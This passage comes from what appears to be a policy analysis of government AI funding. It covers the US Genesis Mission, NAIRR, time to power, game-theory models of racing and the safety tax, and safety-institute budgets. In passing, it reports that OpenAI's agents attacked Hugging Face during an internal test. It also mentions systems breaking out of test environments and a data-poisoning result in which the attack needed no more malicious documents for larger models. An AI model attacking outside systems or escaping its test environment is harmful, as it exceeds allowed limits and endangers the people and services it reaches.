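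The department's first awards, worth over $320 million, went towards a shared platform for scientific data and AI models, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In July 2026 the department chose 278 research projects from more than 5,000 applications. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* reports that universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four.

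UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million* reports that the number of projects had reached 297 by October and that the department's total for the year was $434 million. Most projects have nine-month grants of $500,000 to $750,000 each (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*), an amount a frontier developer could spend on compute in a few hours.

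The larger awards are for scientific work too. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve projects that share $159 million. For example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer replica of its experimental fusion machine, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and an MIT team will use AI to speed up calculations about the particles inside protons and neutrons. Judging by their descriptions, none of the twelve will train a general-purpose model. Genesis is still capability funding, because it pays for specialised models and teaches scientists to use AI, but it mostly spreads the technology.

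AI companies are also giving the programme more than it gives them. Around 70 organisations have joined its consortium, and industry has promised $2.5 billion in compute, model access, tokens (the units in which companies sell AI output) and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that Google's share includes $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. If the companies value these gifts at the prices customers pay, the gifts cost them less than $2.5 billion to provide.

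In return, consortium members get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure, which might speed up commercial AI more than the grants do. The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that began at Brookhaven National Laboratory, is a precedent. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures later won its creators a Nobel Prize. Companies probably would not have paid for decades of laboratory measurements in the hope that somebody would invent AlphaFold. IFP warns against simply handing data and money to companies, and says the partnerships should help government scientists learn from industry.

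The plan came closest to frontier development in its request for new AI supercomputers. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 funding for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would build the supercomputers and support Genesis. Both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's November 2026 draft instead allowed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices.

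Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, so the department was working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that the programme was "limited by funding". Even the full $1.2 billion would have been less than 0.2% of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026.

### Whether the money is new

Much of the $5 billion would have gone to research anyway. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Dahlkamp (2026), in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, describes the $5 billion as part of an effort to redirect federal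 science spending.

Some of the commitments are also uncertain. The Pentagon said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from 2026 and over $1.3 billion from 2027, but Congress had not yet settled the 2027 budget. Agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

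The clearest new money comes from the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave the Energy Department $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. IFP writes that most of the department's Genesis awards instead come from its regular annual budget, which already paid for some of the work.

When the department announced its AI and fusion offices in November 2025, before it had awarded any grants, the journalist Adrian Cho reported scientists' fears that it would carve them out of the $8.2 billion Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. According to AIP, the 2027 budget request proposed money for the new offices alongside cuts to mathematics and computing research and the closure of a facility that studies the atmosphere. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission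 Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The proposed cuts don't prove diversion, since Congress can reject them and the administration might have wanted them anyway.

If the critics are right that Genesis diverts money from other science, though, it adds more to AI funding than if Gil is right that it doesn't and the department has only renamed existing AI projects. Suppose the department moves $1 million from atmospheric measurements to an AI project. Total science spending stays the same, but AI gets an extra $1 million. If the department instead puts the Genesis name on a $1 million AI project it was already funding, neither science spending nor AI spending changes.

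The synthetic biologist Farren Isaacs falls between these cases. In January 2026 the government told him that it was ending the programme behind a grant he was trying to renew. He then won Genesis money for AI that designs genomes, according to *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026). His Yale laboratory was already developing such algorithms, so the award may have kept existing AI research going or shifted the laboratory further towards it. It would be hard to count the whole award as additional AI research.

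Cuts to other federal science funding could outweigh the gain from Genesis over a longer period. The administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House official, told Liu that NSF had for decades funded research that helped produce today's AI, and that future advances might come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists. A researcher at the University of North Carolina said his computer science department had limited recruitment to three graduate researchers since 2024 because money was short.

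A basic research grant may take decades to affect commercial models, so public money could matter very little to frontier AI in 2027 and a good deal in 2040. This delay makes NSF's contribution hard to measure, but that doesn't justify counting it as zero.

### The National AI Research Resource

A modest amount of compute can make a large difference to universities. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The official task force that designed it had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot relied on existing machines and donations.

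In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University estimated in *The NAIRR Pilot: Estimating Compute* that the pilot's first six computing resources had a combined speed of about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, equivalent to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expected to have seventy times as many H100s by the end of that year.

A training run's length depends on how many operations it needs and how many the chips perform each second. Large runs often achieve around 40% of their chips' theoretical speed, which for the whole pilot would be about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the pilot could have trained it in about two and a half days. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken the whole pilot five months.

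In practice, nobody could have done either, because the machines were in different places and many research groups shared them. The pilot could support experiments on small and medium-sized models, but it did not rival the frontier companies even in its first year, and their models have since grown much larger.

NAIRR has outlasted the administration that started it. NSF invited bids in 2025 to run a permanent operations centre, and in April 2026 it told Liu that NAIRR and Genesis were both essential to American leadership in AI. NSF now has to fund NAIRR from a budget that the current administration wants to cut by more than half.

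A dollar spent on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) probably funds more work that would not otherwise happen than a dollar of subsidy to Google. A doctoral student who is refused time on a public computer may have to abandon an experiment, whereas Google would pay for its own chips. If NAIRR speeds up frontier AI, it will most likely do so through published methods.

### When public money attracts private money

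If public funding leads companies to spend more of their own money, comparing budgets understates the effect of that funding. Economists have good evidence that this "crowding in" happens in some industries, but it's harder to say whether it would happen in frontier AI.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) studied defence research in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries across rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, or ones in trouble, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The economists instead predicted each industry's funding from its usual share of the national defence research budget and changes in that budget, which often follow wars and political tensions. For example, an aircraft industry might get more research money because of a new military threat, not because its own prospects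 had changed.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in publicly funded research raised privately funded research by about 5% to 6%. Employment of researchers also rose, so the extra money did not all go to higher salaries. Public research in one country also increased private research in the same industry abroad, which bears on the worry that one government's spending will speed up AI everywhere.

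Applying those percentages to frontier AI gives an absurd answer. If Genesis grew by 10%, or $500 million, a 5% response from the four big companies would be about $36 billion, or more than $70 for each public dollar. The relationship holds for industries where the government pays for a substantial part of the research, and there is no reason to expect it where public money is a fraction of a percent. In addition, the study measured research spending, while most of the $725 billion is for buildings and equipment.

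Public money is more likely to affect what smaller companies do. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied the Energy Department's grants to small businesses. Officials ranked the applicants, so she could compare firms just above the cut-off with similar firms just below it. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, apparently because the company could build a prototype and show investors that its technology worked. The effect was stronger for firms that were short of money. These findings are much more relevant to a start-up with a new kind of AI chip than to Microsoft.

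Public spending may speed up AI research less than expected because some of the money goes to higher pay for the same researchers. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee argues that most research money goes to salaries and training more scientists takes years, so more government spending raises scientists' pay, including at firms that get no public money. He calculated that ignoring this could make research funding look 30% to 50% more effective than it is, and concluded that higher wages crowd out some private research. Experienced AI researchers and advanced chips are scarce too, so extra public money may mostly raise salaries and chip prices.

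Governments can also speed up AI by supplying data that companies can't easily buy. *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied Chinese companies that sold facial recognition to the police. A contract often gave a company access to video from street cameras, and some police forces had many more cameras than others. The economists compared companies whose contracts came with a lot of data to those whose contracts came with little, tracking how much software each produced before and after winning the contract. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software, including products for customers outside government.

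The comparison was between two kinds of government contract, so the payment alone can't explain the difference. Chinese facial recognition companies needed images of faces, and the police had an enormous supply. General-purpose language models learn mainly from text and code that companies can collect or buy, so a government contract would add much less. The result applies better to scientific AI, where government laboratories hold measurements that no company has. On that evidence, the data that Genesis shares with its consortium could matter more than its grants, though mostly for specialised models.

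### Time to power

A company with enough money for a data centre may still have to wait years for electricity. The industry calls this wait "time to power", and governments can shorten it. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said his company had chips it couldn't plug in because it didn't have enough powered buildings ready.

Suppose a company has bought $30 billion of chips that will be useful for five years. The chips lose about $500 million in value every month, whether or not they are used. A 10% subsidy would save the company $3 billion, and so would getting a grid connection six months earlier. The earlier connection would also let the company train its next model six months sooner, which the subsidy couldn't do on its own. Time to power likewise ranks above subsidies in a Carnegie model from June 2026.

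The company could avoid the loss by waiting to buy the chips until the power was ready. But its new model would still be late, and that delay may be worse than the loss for a developer trying to stay ahead of its rivals.

A permit or a grid connection may not add to the overall speed of AI development. If the grid has room for only one more large customer, moving a data centre to the front of the queue makes another customer wait. If that customer is also an AI developer, the government has changed who gets ahead without speeding up the industry. New power stations and transmission lines do more, because they increase the total amount of electricity available. Companies can also get power without waiting for the grid. When xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis, it brought in gas turbines to supply power that the grid couldn't yet provide.

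The effect of government support on the speed of AI development also depends on the country. When Britain speeds up planning permission in an AI Growth Zone, a company may put a data centre in Lincolnshire that it would otherwise have built in Norway or Texas. British ministers would count that as a success, but the company might have trained the same model just as soon at the other site. The same policy would speed up worldwide progress more in the United States, where the leading developers build most of their capacity.

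The US government can also offer land. In July 2026 its nuclear weapons agency chose the contractor Amentum for an AI data centre and energy project at the Savannah River nuclear site, according to a Department of Energy announcement listed by AIP. If a site like this already has good grid connections, a lease could save a developer more time than a grant would, and might earn the government money. Measuring how much a government speeds up AI would therefore require counting the time it saves developers as well as the money it spends.

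### A Manhattan-scale project

Public money could dominate frontier AI if a government spent on the scale of the Manhattan Project, as some advisers to Congress have proposed. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a US project of this kind could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, using around 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 took. The estimate assumes that the project combines the private sector's compute with spending at the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

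The largest known training runs in mid-2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the compute in such runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, they would reach Epoch's figure during 2029. The project would therefore have produced a model of that size one to two years sooner. Nobody has started such a project, so the 2027 date is no longer realistic, but the estimate still roughly indicates how much time a determined government could gain.

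Most of the gain would come from concentrating compute. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American national income, which today would be around $120 billion a year. That is about a sixth of what four companies planned to invest in 2026, though it would have been very large compared with the industry's spending a few years ago. At the current growth rate, adding it to the four companies' spending would bring total investment forward by roughly three months.

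Companies divide their chips among competing models, customers and thousands of smaller experiments. A national project could use a large share of those chips on one model. It would need the legal power or enough money to get them, and Epoch estimated that it would also need more than seven gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. The government could use emergency powers to secure the chips and the electricity.

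Taking chips from companies would also slow the work they were using them for. If the project used a DX rating to put its own orders first, OpenAI and Google might have to delay their next models. The largest model in the country would arrive sooner, but the rest of the industry could progress more slowly. A single enormous training run might also be a poor use of the chips, because developers rely on many smaller experiments to find out what to train next.

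## Whether cheaper computing makes competing developers less safe

Even if public money hardly changes how fast frontier AI advances, it could change how carefully companies build it. A developer that gets its chips at half price can spend the savings on making its system safer or more capable. Its choice will depend partly on what its competitors do, so researchers have studied the question with game theory.

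Their models start from the safety tax, which arises because chips used to test one system for dangerous behaviour can't train the next one at the same time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "alignment tax" and argues that American and Chinese developers are keeping it as low as they can. It gives the example of major laboratories shutting down their safety teams. That is weak evidence, because a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere. As a counterexample, OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

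Cheaper compute lets a developer afford both more safety work and more performance. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) worked out when the result is safer or more dangerous.

### A race with compute to divide

In their model, several developers compete to build a new AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance follows this equation:

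p = B × Xp^β

Xp is the compute a developer spends on performance, and p is the performance it gets. B is the developer's productivity, which might be higher if the developer has better engineers. β (beta) is how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because the measured performance of neural networks tends to rise with compute in roughly this way.

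The equation for safety has an extra term:

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Xs is the compute used for safety, A is the productivity of safety work, and α (alpha) is how strongly safety responds to compute. The extra term allows for the possibility that stronger systems are harder to make safe. If θ (theta) is positive, a developer gets less safety from the same amount of safety compute as performance rises, and a large θ means a large safety tax. If θ is zero, strong and weak systems are equally easy to make safe.

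The quantity s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so the probability is s/(1+s). For example, odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance. In the main version of the model, each developer's risk is independent, so two developers at 90% each have an 81% chance of together causing no disaster.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If one developer has a performance of 3 and the other 1, the stronger one wins three times out of four. The winner gets a prize unless someone causes a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss, d. Each developer also pays for its compute. Developers ignore any harm to the public that isn't included in d.

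### When more compute means less safety

Suppose a developer buys more compute without changing how it divides it, so that Xp and Xs both grow by a factor c. The extra safety work multiplies the odds by c^α. Performance also grows, by c^β, and that multiplies the odds by c^(−θβ). Together:

new s = c^(α − θβ) × old s

The odds improve if α is larger than θβ and get worse if it is smaller. Jensen and colleagues find that the same comparison determines how the price of compute affects safety when developers are identical. In that case, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, and cheaper compute improves safety when θ is below that threshold. (Their introduction reverses this condition, which contradicts their derivation.)

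For two developers with α and β both at 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Each starts with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, so the chance of no disaster is 81%. Their compute then doubles while the split stays fixed. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so each developer's odds fall to about 7.6 to 1 and the chance of no disaster falls to about 78%. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is +0.25, so the odds rise to about 10.7 to 1 and the chance rises to about 84%.

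In equilibrium the split changes too, because each developer chooses the one that serves it best given what the other does, and this makes both effects smaller. Suppose a disaster would cost each developer half the value of the prize, and the price of compute halves. In the solution, both developers buy about twice as much compute. With θ at 1.5, they raise the share they spend on safety from 50% to 54%, because extra safety is worth more to them when the danger is greater. The chance of no disaster then falls only to about 80%. With θ at 0.5, they reduce the safety share from 33% to 30%, and the chance rises only to about 83%.

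The inputs in this example are made up, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But they show that a price cut can raise or lower safety even when every developer acts sensibly given its own goals.

### Cheaper compute for one developer

Governments usually help particular companies. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a safe outcome almost certain, as long as a disaster would harm the developers. That developer's rivals can then barely compete, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of on staying ahead of them.

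Smaller subsidies can make developers less safe. When Jensen and colleagues lowered one developer's price and held the other's fixed, safety at first got worse unless θ was low, and it improved only once the advantage became overwhelming. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary by the same researchers, adds that a small lead can be especially dangerous because the laggard may see a chance to catch up by cutting corners.

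The largest companies already spend so much that a government would need something like a national AI project to create an overwhelming advantage. That would also create a monopoly. In the model, the monopoly's only effect is to improve safety, but AI Now would regard it as a harm in itself.

If the government can afford only a modest subsidy, safety depends on which developer gets it. In one example, the leader gets twice as much performance as the laggard from the same compute, and the subsidy halves the price of compute for whichever developer receives it. When the safety tax is large, subsidising the leader is safer. The leader then feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, whereas a subsidised laggard still has reason to skimp on safety and puts more pressure on the leader. When the safety tax is small, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and it can be better to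 help the laggard keep up. At the highest values of θ in the example, the safest policy was to subsidise neither developer.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidising the more careful developer is the better choice for safety only in some cases. They first define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy, the careful developer is the better one to subsidise. If the competitor is only a little overconfident, subsidising the competitor can do more for safety. Cheap compute makes the careful developer a stronger rival, and the competitor may respond by taking more risks. If the competitor gets the subsidy instead, the careful developer won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

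Even the finding about very overconfident competitors depends on the assumption that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and it doesn't generally hold when every developer carries its own risk of causing one. The second assumption looks closer to reality, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Jensen and colleagues also tried defining a careful developer as one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under that definition, subsidising the less careful developer was safer for many combinations of the model's other parameters.

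A minister who gives a discount to the company with the better safety reputation could therefore make the industry more dangerous. The difficulty is that a developer can use the discounted chips for any purpose, not only for safety. In their summary, the researchers say that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that it is "probably much better" to give the discount only to developers who pass a safety audit, one of the funding designs described earlier. This is their judgement, not a result of their model, which contains no audits. An earlier model by Han and colleagues (2021), which the 2023 paper cites, includes rewards for safe development and taxes on unsafe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but the taxes, unlike the rewards, could also hold back useful innovation.

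### An unmeasured safety tax

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their equations algebraically, so they had a computer find the equilibrium for many combinations of numbers and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They call the results "robust observations" and not strict mathematics. A larger problem for policymakers is that nobody has measured θ for the disasters that matter.

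The paper mentions some evidence that scores on safety benchmarks improve with compute, and that training a chatbot to be harmless scales with model size about as well as training it to be helpful. This is encouraging, but training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers falls far short of building a system that would never break out of its test environment.

The data-poisoning study on Isambard-AI suggests the opposite for one kind of risk, because the attack needed no more malicious documents for a larger model. A developer who trains on ten times as much text would have to find the same few malicious documents among ten times as much material, which looks like a positive θ.

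The threshold also depends on α. If safety research needs people and time more than chips, α is small, and cheaper compute is more likely to do harm. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.5, θ would only have to exceed 0.2.

The safety tax might be small where customers insist on safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Few people would buy one that crashed, even if it otherwise performed well. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a similar incentive for companies that sell access to language models. Firms that build products on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. The provider can then recover its spending on safety through higher fees. In that paper, more competition among the firms building products generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

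But customers pay mostly for protection from losses they would bear themselves. A bank will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't leak account details, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the chatbot would help a stranger design a pathogen. The safety tax could therefore be low for everyday failures and high for catastrophes, and a single θ can't represent both.

### If speed pays in itself

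Jensen and colleagues assume that the prize doesn't depend on how good the winning system is or when it arrives. They acknowledge that their result about very large subsidies may not hold if developers want powerful AI sooner for its own sake. AI companies clearly benefit from better systems before anyone wins, because they can sell them.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to top speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady pace slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

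Both firms race if the risk is low. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may hold back without government intervention, but only if they think the danger is serious.

The model treats development as free, so it can't directly represent a fall in the price of compute. But cheaper compute would probably raise the top speed at which firms can develop capability. In the simplest version of the model, the annual risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose that each unit of capability the two firms gain together raises their profits by 4%, that safety advances by half a unit a year, and that the top speed is one unit a year. Racing then makes profits grow two percentage points a year faster than keeping level with safety, so the firms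 would do better to hold back only if racing carried an annual risk of disaster above 2%. If cheaper compute doubles the top speed, racing adds six points instead of two, and the firms would tolerate an annual risk of up to 6%.

Funding safety research would have the opposite effect by raising the threshold faster. In the model, faster safety progress favours restraint, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

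### More developers in the race

In the 2023 model, developers can't join the race or drop out. This is a serious gap for a study of subsidies, because cheap public compute may bring in developers who couldn't otherwise compete.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), a well-known earlier model, describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on precautions to finish first. More teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Compute prices play no part in the model because the teams' abilities are given from the start. Jensen and colleagues changed this by making developers buy their performance.

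The models give different results on whether openness makes developers safer. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger secret lead before its rival responds. The difference probably comes from timing. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so a team that learns it is narrowly behind has a strong incentive to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other and adjust their speed, which is closer to how AI companies behave.

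*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on how many firms are racing. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the danger, because developers have room for both speed and safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger. Firms in such a crowded race keep going even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good on average. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work, they do so because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

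Whether today's frontier developers are above or below the critical number depends on how much they expect to gain from AGI and how dangerous it is, which the companies dispute. According to the paper, a public AI project could also help if it really put safety before speed, partly because private competitors would then behave more cautiously.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race, in which laboratories choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. If three laboratories followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the chance would fall to 6%, but development would take 69 months instead of 18.

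The gap is large because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, but gets the full benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance of winning the prize. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the group would require.

Gan's percentages deserve little weight on their own. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not an estimate from data, and starting from 25% instead shrinks the gap between racing and the common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. The paper is a preprint by a single economist, who used AI software to derive and check the algebra and says he checked all the output. It also uses the same underlying model as his *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Bueno de Mesquita's and Armstrong's models, which don't rely on Gan's numbers,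 support the general point that more competitors make the race riskier.

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings about capability immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. The European Union's publication rule for its shared supercomputers is a small step in that direction. In practice, companies publish late and keep their best methods private, and Gan notes that foreign rivals would read the findings too. His model also leaves out the risk that criminals could use the published findings.

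### People in a simulated race

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how 338 people behaved in a simple race. Participants raced in pairs, each repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Every unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

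The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and a participant's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the previous round. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks.

This is weak support for the worry that a subsidy for one developer will push the other to cut corners. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The effect of being behind applied when both players had just played safe, and it was statistically significant in one of their two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The players also risked only their own winnings. In a real AI race, a disaster would also hit the other developer and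 everybody else, which could make people more careful or less.

### Developers that offset safety rules

A funder could avoid the price problem by requiring every developer to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety. Gan tests this by raising the share from 5% to 25% at all three laboratories. They respond by moving compute from customers to capability research, whose share rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the laboratories also faced a common limit on capability research. Laboratories also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it becomes a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach if they kept to their old speed.

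If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three, which is less than one laboratory's share of a third. A subsidy that pays a single careful company to slow down would have the same problem.

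The 2023 model assumes that every chip goes to performance or safety, which leaves out customers. A developer might use cheap compute to answer more questions from paying users, which needn't make its next system more capable or less safe. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking it from research gives safety work more time but makes customers wait longer for better systems. Taking it from research sacrifices less if customers couldn't make much use of the chips that become free once development is complete. Otherwise, it is better to take it from customers.

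Safety research currently gets little computing power. According to Anthropic figures cited by Gan, safety accounted for about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% when enough compute moves from customers to safety that customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services, and more of that compute is used early on. The calculation covers one regulated laboratory and does not include competitors' reactions.

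A government could supply the extra compute and reserve it for safety work, without taking any from customers or capability research. The developer might then switch the chips it had been using for safety to building its next system. To prevent that, the government would have to check the use of all the developer's compute, including the chips the developer had bought itself.

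## How public budgets divide between building AI and limiting its harms

Governments need inspectors to check how companies use their chips, but have so far hired few. CAISI, the US office that tests frontier models, received $10 million for the fiscal year ending in September 2026. The Energy Department reportedly awarded $434 million in grants in the first year of the Genesis Mission. Other figures would make the gap look larger or smaller, so a ratio of capability funding to safety funding means little unless it is clear what each total includes.

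### What five governments spend

The two halves of a row below often cover different periods, so dividing one by the other can mislead. An empty cell means that a figure is missing, not that the government spent nothing; Canada, for example, has an AI safety institute.

| Government | Capability funding | Period and coverage | Safety capacity | Period and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $434 million | First year, to October 2026; Energy Department's Genesis grants | $10 million | Fiscal 2026; CAISI's appropriation |
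| United States | Over $5 billion | Several years; Genesis commitments by more than 15 agencies | $10 million | Split over two years; loan to CAISI |
| United States | $46 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027; military AI infrastructure | $27–28 million | Requested for fiscal 2027; CAISI |
| United Kingdom | £500 million | Overall budget; Sovereign AI unit | £240 million (about £66 million a year) | Awarded in 2025; UK AISI |
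| United Kingdom | £140 million | 2026 Budget; Sovereign AI unit | £120 million | 2026 Budget; extra money for UK AISI |
| European Union | €20 billion | Announced by 2025; AI gigafactories | | |
| Canada | Up to C$240 million | 2025; Cohere's computing project | | |
| Canada | Up to C$1.6 billion | Announced October 2026, paid in stages; shares in Cohere | | |
| China | | | | |

The American safety figures are the most reliable because most of them come from budget documents. The £66 million and £240 million for UK AISI come from the Bloomberg column in Mint, not from a Treasury table. They are at least consistent, since £240 million would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. The extra £120 million will raise the annual figure, but how much depends on how many years it has to cover.

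On these numbers, Britain divides its money much more evenly than the United States. The 2026 Budget gave the Sovereign AI unit about £1.17 for every extra pound it gave UK AISI. If the £60 million Cyber Shield and the £40 million National Agentic Security Unit count as protection, protection gets the larger share, at £220 million. But these figures cover only a few new items in one Budget, and leave out the Isambard-AI and Cambridge supercomputers and whatever universities and the armed forces spend on AI. It is also doubtful whether the Cyber Shield should count as protection, because it will fund more capable AI agents.

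Canada's purchase of shares also differs from the other items because the government will own part of Cohere and may be able to sell its stake later, whereas it can't recover money spent on testers' salaries. Comparing the C$1.6 billion share purchase with an annual testing budget would therefore exaggerate the cost of building AI.

### CAISI's $10 million

CAISI has received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The congressional statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* sets aside at least $55 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses CAISI, including up to $10 million for CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the AI total as $56 million, which pays for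 93 posts.

A loan brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal computer systems, is lending it $10 million over two years. Since May 2025, the fund has prioritized full repayment, with possible exceptions for urgent cybersecurity and IT projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If CAISI has to repay the loan from later budgets, the loan will let it spend money sooner without increasing its total spending over time.

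The Trump administration asked Congress for a much larger CAISI budget for fiscal 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing, puts the request at $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by NIST officials Gates and Szakal, puts it at $28 million. Both figures imply an increase from about $11 million. The higher figure seems to assign CAISI an inflation adjustment of just under $1 million that covers all of NIST's AI work.

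About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating the capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models and to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The administration presents the whole increase as a way to speed up innovation and spread the use of American AI worldwide, so counting all of CAISI's money as safety capacity slightly overstates that capacity.

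The rest of NIST would shrink. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although $663 million of that drop comes from ending projects that members of Congress had added for a single year. AI is the only programme the request would expand. Cybersecurity and privacy research would fall from $88 million to $85 million, even though better cyber defences also help against hackers who use AI.

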